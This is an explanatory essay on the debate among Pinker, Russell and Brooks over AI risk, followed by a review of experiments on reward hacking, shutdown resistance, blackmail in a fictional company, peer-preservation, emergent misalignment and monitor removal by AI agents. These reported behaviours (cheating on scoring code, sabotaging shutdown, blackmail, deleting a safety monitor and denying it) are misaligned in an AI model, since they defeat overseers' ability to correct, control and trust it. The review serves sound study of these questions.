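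By 2020 Pinker did object to some of the warnings. He said that he favored testing systems and anticipating failures, but that exotic stories about the end of the species weren't part of ordinary safety engineering. He feared that clever people would neglect climate change and pandemics to study a risk that was almost certainly tiny. The same reasoning, he said, could justify precautions against the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils". Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding them, it would be sensible to ask whether that was a good idea.

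They were closer on the likely outcome than they sounded. Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and either solve the problem or restrict the technology. He expected people to be competent in the end, partly because someone had described the failures in advance, including the absurd ones.

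### Brooks's 2017 sentence

Russell's 2019 article also criticizes Brooks. To explain the orthogonality thesis, Russell points out that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. He then says that the "most explicit critique" of the thesis comes from Brooks. Brooks thought that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by humans would have to understand "the ways in which it was causing problems" for them.

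The sentence comes from Brooks (2017), an essay on seven mistakes people make in predicting the future of AI. In 2014 Brooks had argued only against malevolent machines. Here he separates machines that come to dislike people from machines whose values differ from ours, and the sentence is about the second kind. It answers an unnamed author who had written that a machine whose only goal was to make paper clips might invent incredible technologies, although its decisions would be "just plain dumb". Brooks replied that such a program could never exist in any version of the real world, and that it was just plain dumb to think that technology might evolve that way.

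Taken literally, the sentence is about understanding. Brooks rules out a program that can outwit a whole society but doesn't see the trouble it is causing. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can fully agree, because the thesis is about goals. The unnamed author didn't describe a machine that lacked understanding either. In the passage Brooks quotes, the machine's decisions are dumb by human standards, but nothing suggests that it fails to notice the people it is turning into paper clips.

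But Russell had some reason to read the sentence as he did. It appears under the heading "Misaligned Values", and Brooks offers it as a reason not to worry about machines that don't share our values. That reasoning works only if a program that understood the harm it was causing would stop. Brooks never states this assumption. If he accepted it, he was making a claim about goals after all, and that claim conflicts at least with how people use the orthogonality thesis in practice.

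Russell answered that a program like this is inevitable, given how Brooks had set up the case. If the best plan for reaching the machine's goals causes problems for people, the goals must have left out something people value. The machine "may well be aware" of the problems, he wrote, but they are "none of its concern". This is a good answer to the step Brooks left out, but it doesn't contradict the sentence Russell quoted, because a machine that is aware of the problems is not the program Brooks thought impossible.

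The answer is also slightly incomplete. A goal can include something people value but give it too little weight, as when the dam controller counted each house at 0.05 points. The bad behavior is inevitable only for a machine that already has such a goal, but Brooks was predicting that engineers would never end up building one. His prediction is closer to the designer-competence claim, and it needs evidence about engineers.

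Brooks supplies some of that evidence himself. He says that after he buys a plane ticket, websites show him advertisements for tickets to the same city. He blames "poorly designed evaluation functions", meaning that engineers gave the software a bad measure of success. He sees this as a fault of unintelligent software, but more intelligence would only help with a bad measure if the software were trying to do what its designers really wanted.

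Brooks also dismissed the unnamed author's call for mathematical proof that an AI's goals match ours. He wrote that humans lived and worked for thousands of years with horses, which have their own desires and superhuman strength, even though they had "not a single theorem about horses". This is a good example of people managing something stronger than themselves, but they could outthink the horses and breed from the docile ones.

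### Pinker since 2023

Pinker repeated both of his main arguments in a December 2023 interview, which Quillette published as *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*. He said that "motivation is independent of calculation" and that an intelligent system will pursue whatever goals its makers program into it. Soon afterward he said that systems which pursue one goal at all costs are "artificially stupid", because intelligence consists of satisfying many goals.

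He now explained where such stupidity might come from. In deep learning, he said, engineers give a neural network a goal and train it to reduce its errors, and the network's method ends up spread across billions of connections that nobody can interpret. That is why people worry that the network will solve a problem in an unforeseen and harmful way. Pinker preferred systems with explicit goals and constraints, which people could inspect and tell "what not to do". He thought future AI would plausibly combine the two approaches.

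This is a significant change from calling the misdirected-goal stories self-refuting. If deep learning can produce the fault, the stories describe a weakness of a real method, the one behind today's leading models. Loosemore had concluded nearly the opposite. He blamed machines with explicit goals and trusted designs closer to neural networks. Pinker may also have overstated how much deep learning systems focus on a single goal. Developers train a language model on one error signal at a time, but the finished model usually balances a user's request against many other considerations.

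Pinker also repeated his doubts about superintelligence. Psychologists measure general intelligence by how people's scores on different tests correlate, he said, so nobody knows what it would mean for a machine to be 100 times smarter than Einstein. Hanania had similarly suggested to him in an email exchange (*Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*) that arguments about such test scores had primed people to place animals and machines on a single scale. They may both be right to doubt that scale, but the chimpanzees in Russell's argument are still at our mercy.

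Pinker returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. On September 26, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepted that the dangers of AI are real but warned that "doomerism may be counterproductive". He declined to debate in person because, he said, such debates are confrontational and a poor way to find the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed about debates but called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". On November 23, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) discussed intelligence, consciousness, altruism and "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".

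Pinker had drawn much the same distinction in 2020, when he told Russell that people ought to anticipate reasonable risks but that the word "existential" didn't help. This position is easier to defend than his 2018 argument that engineers would never be moronic enough to build the machines in the stories. Someone who accepts that the dangers are real can admit that engineers will make serious mistakes, and deny only that the mistakes could end humanity. But that denial needs a different defense, because the designers' competence doesn't determine how much damage a mistake could do or whether people could still correct it.

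Four days after the November essay, Shermer (2026) interviewed Pinker in the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. One of the advertised questions was whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Pinker has been answering no since 2015, and Russell agrees. They disagree about whether a machine without that desire could still have a reason to take power.

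## Experiments on whether AI systems act on what they understand

Pinker and Russell argued about machines nobody had built. Researchers can now give a language model a task, watch what it does, and check separately whether it understood what the user wanted.

These experiments need to check both what a model understands and what it does. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program that fails its tests, and the model deletes the tests. It may have understood the request as only to stop the error messages, or it may have understood that the user wanted a working program and deleted the tests anyway. Only the second case counts against the claim that a machine that knows what people mean will do what they mean.

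Researchers have several ways to find out what a model understood:

- They ask it afterward whether its conduct was what the user wanted.
- They read the reasoning it writes out before it acts.
- They look for signs of the user's wishes in its internal activity.
- They state the wishes more clearly and see whether its behavior changes.

Each method can give misleading results. A model may answer "no" to a question just because the question sounds accusing. The reasoning it writes may not be the process that produced its action. Its internal activity may contain information that has no effect on its behavior. And a clearer instruction may give a model a stronger reason to comply, not just a better idea of what the user wants.

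### Models that cheat and can say so

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the task behind it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes cases involving OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code worked out the correct answer, compared it with the program's output, and timed the program. o3 wrote a program that found the scoring code's answer and returned it, after disabling a function the timer relied on. This made the program seem correct and almost infinitely fast.

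METR asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks where it had cheated, it reliably said it had done what the user wanted. So o3 wasn't just saying "no" whenever somebody questioned it, although a misunderstanding could still explain why it cheated on those other tasks.

Clearer instructions made little difference. On another task, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when METR told it to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat. When the instructions said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, it cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR contrasts o3 with an older AI system that exploited the scoring in a boat-racing game. That system knew nothing about boats or races, so it couldn't have known that it was cheating.

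How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR caught it cheating in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, where o3 could read the entire scoring code, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs. These figures are for an early version of o3, and METR may have missed some cases. METR also warns that o3 could probably tell that the story about the scientists was contrived, and that it might treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. The game explanation fits poorly with o3's ten answers of "no".

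These results support the weakest version of the misunderstanding objection, that a capable machine will know what people mean, but count against the stronger version, that it will therefore do what they mean. METR attributes the cheating to training that rewards high scores, and to its tests being more like the tasks used to train models to score well than those used to train them to follow instructions. More training in following instructions might solve the problem. But METR considered the cheating fairly harmless mainly because o3 did it openly and clumsily, and a far more capable system might cheat covertly and skillfully. Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could also teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

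In a larger experiment a year later, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents three kinds of prediction task, each with a shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. In one task, many rows came from the same users, so an agent could look up a user's known results instead of learning to predict them. That lookup is useless for a new user. Each agent did 180 runs, and in half of them the instructions warned against such shortcuts.

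| Agent | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Prasad and colleagues also had an AI judge look for signs that the agents recognized what they were doing. Six of the seven agents showed such signs in at least 88% of the runs in which they cheated. The seventh, Kimi, showed none in 16 of the 34 runs in which it cheated.

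This measure of awareness is looser than METR's question, because an agent could count as aware just by naming the shortcut. DeepSeek presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its cheating runs, which isn't how people usually describe breaking a rule. In the runs without a warning, the instructions asked for a high score and didn't mention validity, so an agent might reasonably have thought the user wouldn't mind. The runs with a warning better test whether agents do what they know people want, and more than half of those still ended in cheating.

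GPT-5.4 cheated much less when warned, so stating the user's wishes clearly changed its behavior. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they went along made almost no difference. They cheated in 56.3% of runs when asked and 55.6% otherwise. The same agent also cheated on some runs but not on others with the same structure, which Prasad and colleagues take to mean that cheating is a tendency developers could in principle reduce. Their tasks used made-up data and put nobody at risk, so the percentages can't be used to predict what a far more powerful system would do with a power grid.

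### Signs of intent inside a model

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, measured models' understanding from their internal activity, without asking them any questions. Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. In one message the sender is proud of it and wants recognition, while in the other the sender wants blunt criticism. Both messages end with the same words. Kwon recorded a model's internal activity just before it replied, and trained a simple classifier to identify from this activity which kind of message the model had received.

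The classifier was right every time in all six models, even on phrasings that were not in its training data. A classifier given only the words did no better than chance. The original classifier was still right 87% to 95% of the time when the sender never stated a preference and the model had to infer it, for example from a mention that the birdhouse was a present for the sender's mother.

Three of the six models often failed to act on this information. When the sender wanted only recognition, they gave it without unwanted feedback 57% to 65% of the time. Kwon then added a pattern closely related to the sender's intent to the models' internal activity, and the rate rose to between 85% and 98%. This makes the comparison with tree rings less worrying, since altering something related to the stored information also changed the behavior. At full strength, though, the added pattern could make a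 model ignore an explicit request.

In two of the models, the classifier worked 99% of the time even before developers had trained the models to follow instructions. By predicting text, these models had learned to recognize what people want, but they still had to learn to act on it.

Model size doesn't explain the study's results overall, since a Mistral model did well and a slightly larger Llama model did not. Among the three Qwen models, though, only the largest did well, which a sceptic could take as a sign that the gap closes as models improve. Kwon declines to draw a general rule from six models. Also, a model gains nothing by giving unwanted advice about a birdhouse, whereas o3 could get a higher score by cheating on METR's tasks. Withholding the advice is therefore weak evidence that a model will also refrain from cheating.

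In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model before it cheats. From everyday stories that didn't involve cheating, they extracted a pattern of internal activity that represents a task going badly. In three openly available models, the pattern grew stronger as failures piled up, and on very hard or impossible coding tasks it rose over the steps before a model cheated. Weakening the pattern moderately made one model, Qwen, cheat less, but weakening it further made Qwen read failed tests as passes. A model that cheats less may therefore have lost track of whether it is failing, rather than become more faithful to its user. In GPT-OSS, the pattern was a poor warning sign because it didn't distinguish cheating from honest failure.

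### Replacement and shutdown

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) bears more directly on the claim that AI systems have no drives than cheating on a test does, because cheating requires no wish to survive. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company, where they read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Some tried to blackmail him.

In one version of the story, the company's plans conflicted with a goal Anthropic had given the model. In another, the model had no explicit goal, and the emails said its replacement would have exactly the same goals. Most models still used blackmail in the second version.

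The comparison is useful because Russell's coffee robot would behave differently in the two versions. It has no reason to resist a replacement that will make the same coffee, so a model that resists anyway must have some other reason or doubt what the emails say. In the models' written reasoning, some doubted that the replacement really shared their goals, and some simply asserted that self-preservation mattered. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behavior came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning or suspicion of the setup, and guessed that all three contributed. The experiment contradicts a flat prediction that machines that never evolved won't try to preserve themselves, but it doesn't establish that these models have a lasting drive to do so.

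In other experiments, a model working on a task learns partway through that finishing it will conflict with an order to shut down. Some models have interfered with the shutdown. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind examined one such test and argued that the models interfered because the user had asked for two incompatible things and left them unsure which took priority. The models stopped resisting when the researchers made it clear that the shutdown took priority, even if the researchers added that a newer model would take over. They also did not resist when the researchers ordered the shutdown after the task was finished.

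If the researchers are right, their result supports the no-drives claim, since a model with a strong instinct to survive would have resisted a clearly worded order too. But it would count against the misunderstanding objection, because some of the most capable models of 2025 had misjudged which of two wishes their user cared about more.

The result is also compatible with Russell's argument. The coffee robot resists shutdown only while it has coffee to deliver, and these models behaved the same way. An instruction that puts the shutdown first could work by changing the model's goal, not only by clearing up confusion. The instruction worked well here, but like the penalty for touching the coffee robot's switch, it covers a conflict that somebody had already noticed.

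A later, larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown to complete a simple task. Clearer instructions again affected the results. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. Behavior that depends so much on where an instruction appears doesn't look like a firm drive to survive or a firm commitment to accept shutdown.

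Models have also protected one another. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang) describes models that inflated another model's scores or tampered with the mechanism that would shut it down, often with no explicit incentive. The coffee argument doesn't easily explain this, because a robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has no general reason to save other robots. Imitation might explain it. Researchers at the University of California suggested that the models could be copying the human habit of protecting loved ones, and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). If so, this is an example of the imitation that Bengio and colleagues warned about.

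### Chimpanzees and actors

In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then Herb Terrace, who had taught a chimpanzee named Nim, reviewed his recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on scheming by AI is repeating these mistakes. Scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend. Summerfield and colleagues complain that researchers rely on anecdotes, leave out control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe the results in language that assumes the systems have beliefs and desires. They don't claim that AI systems can't scheme.

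One of their anecdotes is about GPT-4, which became famous for deceiving a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Accounts of the episode often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

They also point out that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between the two, nobody will consider it dangerous. A model that wavers between finishing its work and shutting down may be doing the same thing. The blackmail story's designers acknowledged a further problem. The story closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so we can learn little from the result about how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

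Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster on stage. The audience can't learn from the performance what the actor wants or how he will behave at home. This is a good reason not to infer a hidden desire for survival from the blackmail experiment. It is less reassuring about what a model will do, because an agent playing the same role with access to a real email account can send real blackmail.

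The criticism applies least to the cheating experiments, which gave models programming tasks and involved no villains. In a similar study, AI agents played against a strong chess program, and o3 tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues themselves agree that this was an attempt to cheat. They object only to the study's broader definition of a hack, which could include an unexpected move that was just bad.

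Since then, AI agents have also misbehaved outside fictional scenarios. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task, an incident recalled in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This happened in only a small number of runs, but it shows that a test can cause harm outside the test environment even when researchers intend to contain it. It doesn't settle whether the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, which is what matters for the misunderstanding objection.

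METR also studied the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. This judgment is about what the agents could have done on a small scale, and it is not evidence that they could resist a determined effort to stop them.

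### Bad behavior that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of responding to programming requests with code that contained security flaws. Afterward, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behavior that appears after training on narrow bad behavior.

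In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They tested the resulting models with 44 questions and counted only answers that showed malice toward humans or promoted something illegal or unethical. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Models trained on correct advice didn't change in this way.

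In these experiments, models produced hostile text although nobody had trained them to be hostile to people. Most replies to the malice claim instead describe an indifferent machine that does harm as a side effect. The hostility was not quite an accident, though, because the researchers had deliberately written the bad advice. Wang and colleagues got weaker results from more ordinary data. Text written by humans produced broad misalignment only when the training also left the model slightly incoherent or the model was slightly misaligned to begin with. Training a model to cheat on real coding tasks is closer to something a company might do by mistake. It increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't make the model broadly malicious.

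The same results count against a simple form of the moral convergence claim. Training on a few thousand examples made GPT-4o's answers malicious, though it could still write coherently, so whatever intelligence it had did not keep it behaving well. Someone who thinks that only a superintelligence would discover moral truth can reply that GPT-4o was not nearly intelligent enough, and no experiment on present models can refute that.

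Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models. They found a pattern of activity, which they labeled a "toxic persona", in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Some models that had learned from rewards for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. These findings support the idea that the models were playing a character. It took only about 200 good examples to fully suppress the misbehavior that training on insecure code had caused.

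The character may come from fiction. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces similar patterns in four models to web pages with stories about villains and domination. Training models on those pages didn't reliably make them misbehave, but training them on question-and-answer examples made from the same material did, so the form of the material matters as well as its content. The truth of the examples may also matter. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), training models against their own beliefs could make them misaligned.

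Models' descriptions of themselves do not always match their behavior. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes training versions of one model on six kinds of bad example. Some of the versions behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others also behaved harmfully but described themselves as aligned. A model of the second kind might have answered "yes" to METR's question, but that answer would not have shown that it misunderstood its user.

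### OpenAI's attempt to train for intent

One sceptic's solution to the paperclip machine problem was to program the machine to make paperclips "in the way that I mean". OpenAI is now trying something similar. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's stated reason, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

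OpenAI wants its models to follow the Spec as well as understand it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods to teach them its values. It evidently doesn't expect models to become more faithful to the Spec automatically as they get smarter. A week earlier, it had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

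Even a model that understood its user perfectly would need a rule for acting on that understanding. In a Model Spec passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, but also against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Under the Spec, if a user asks the model to send an angry email that it predicts the user will regret, the model can point this out and help the user reflect, but should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. Models should also support attempts to correct them or shut them down. These rules slightly support the designer-competence claim, because they are evidence that designers have noticed the problems Russell and Bensinger described, but they are not evidence that the training works.

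Mowshowitz thinks many of the Spec's new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI moved its rule about controlling side effects to a level where users can override it, though he adds that the change may make no practical difference. Harmful side effects are the main danger in the reply that an indifferent machine can do damage without malice.

Another rule requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a test. Models do sometimes suspect that they are being tested. In the shutdown experiment that Google DeepMind examined, Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown might be a trick or part of the puzzle. A model may behave worse in a test than in real work if it thinks a danger is part of a game, or better if it thinks people are watching. So if a new model misbehaves less in tests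 than an older one, its developers still need to find out whether it behaves as well when nothing suggests a test. This will probably be harder with far more capable systems, which should be better at distinguishing tests from real work.
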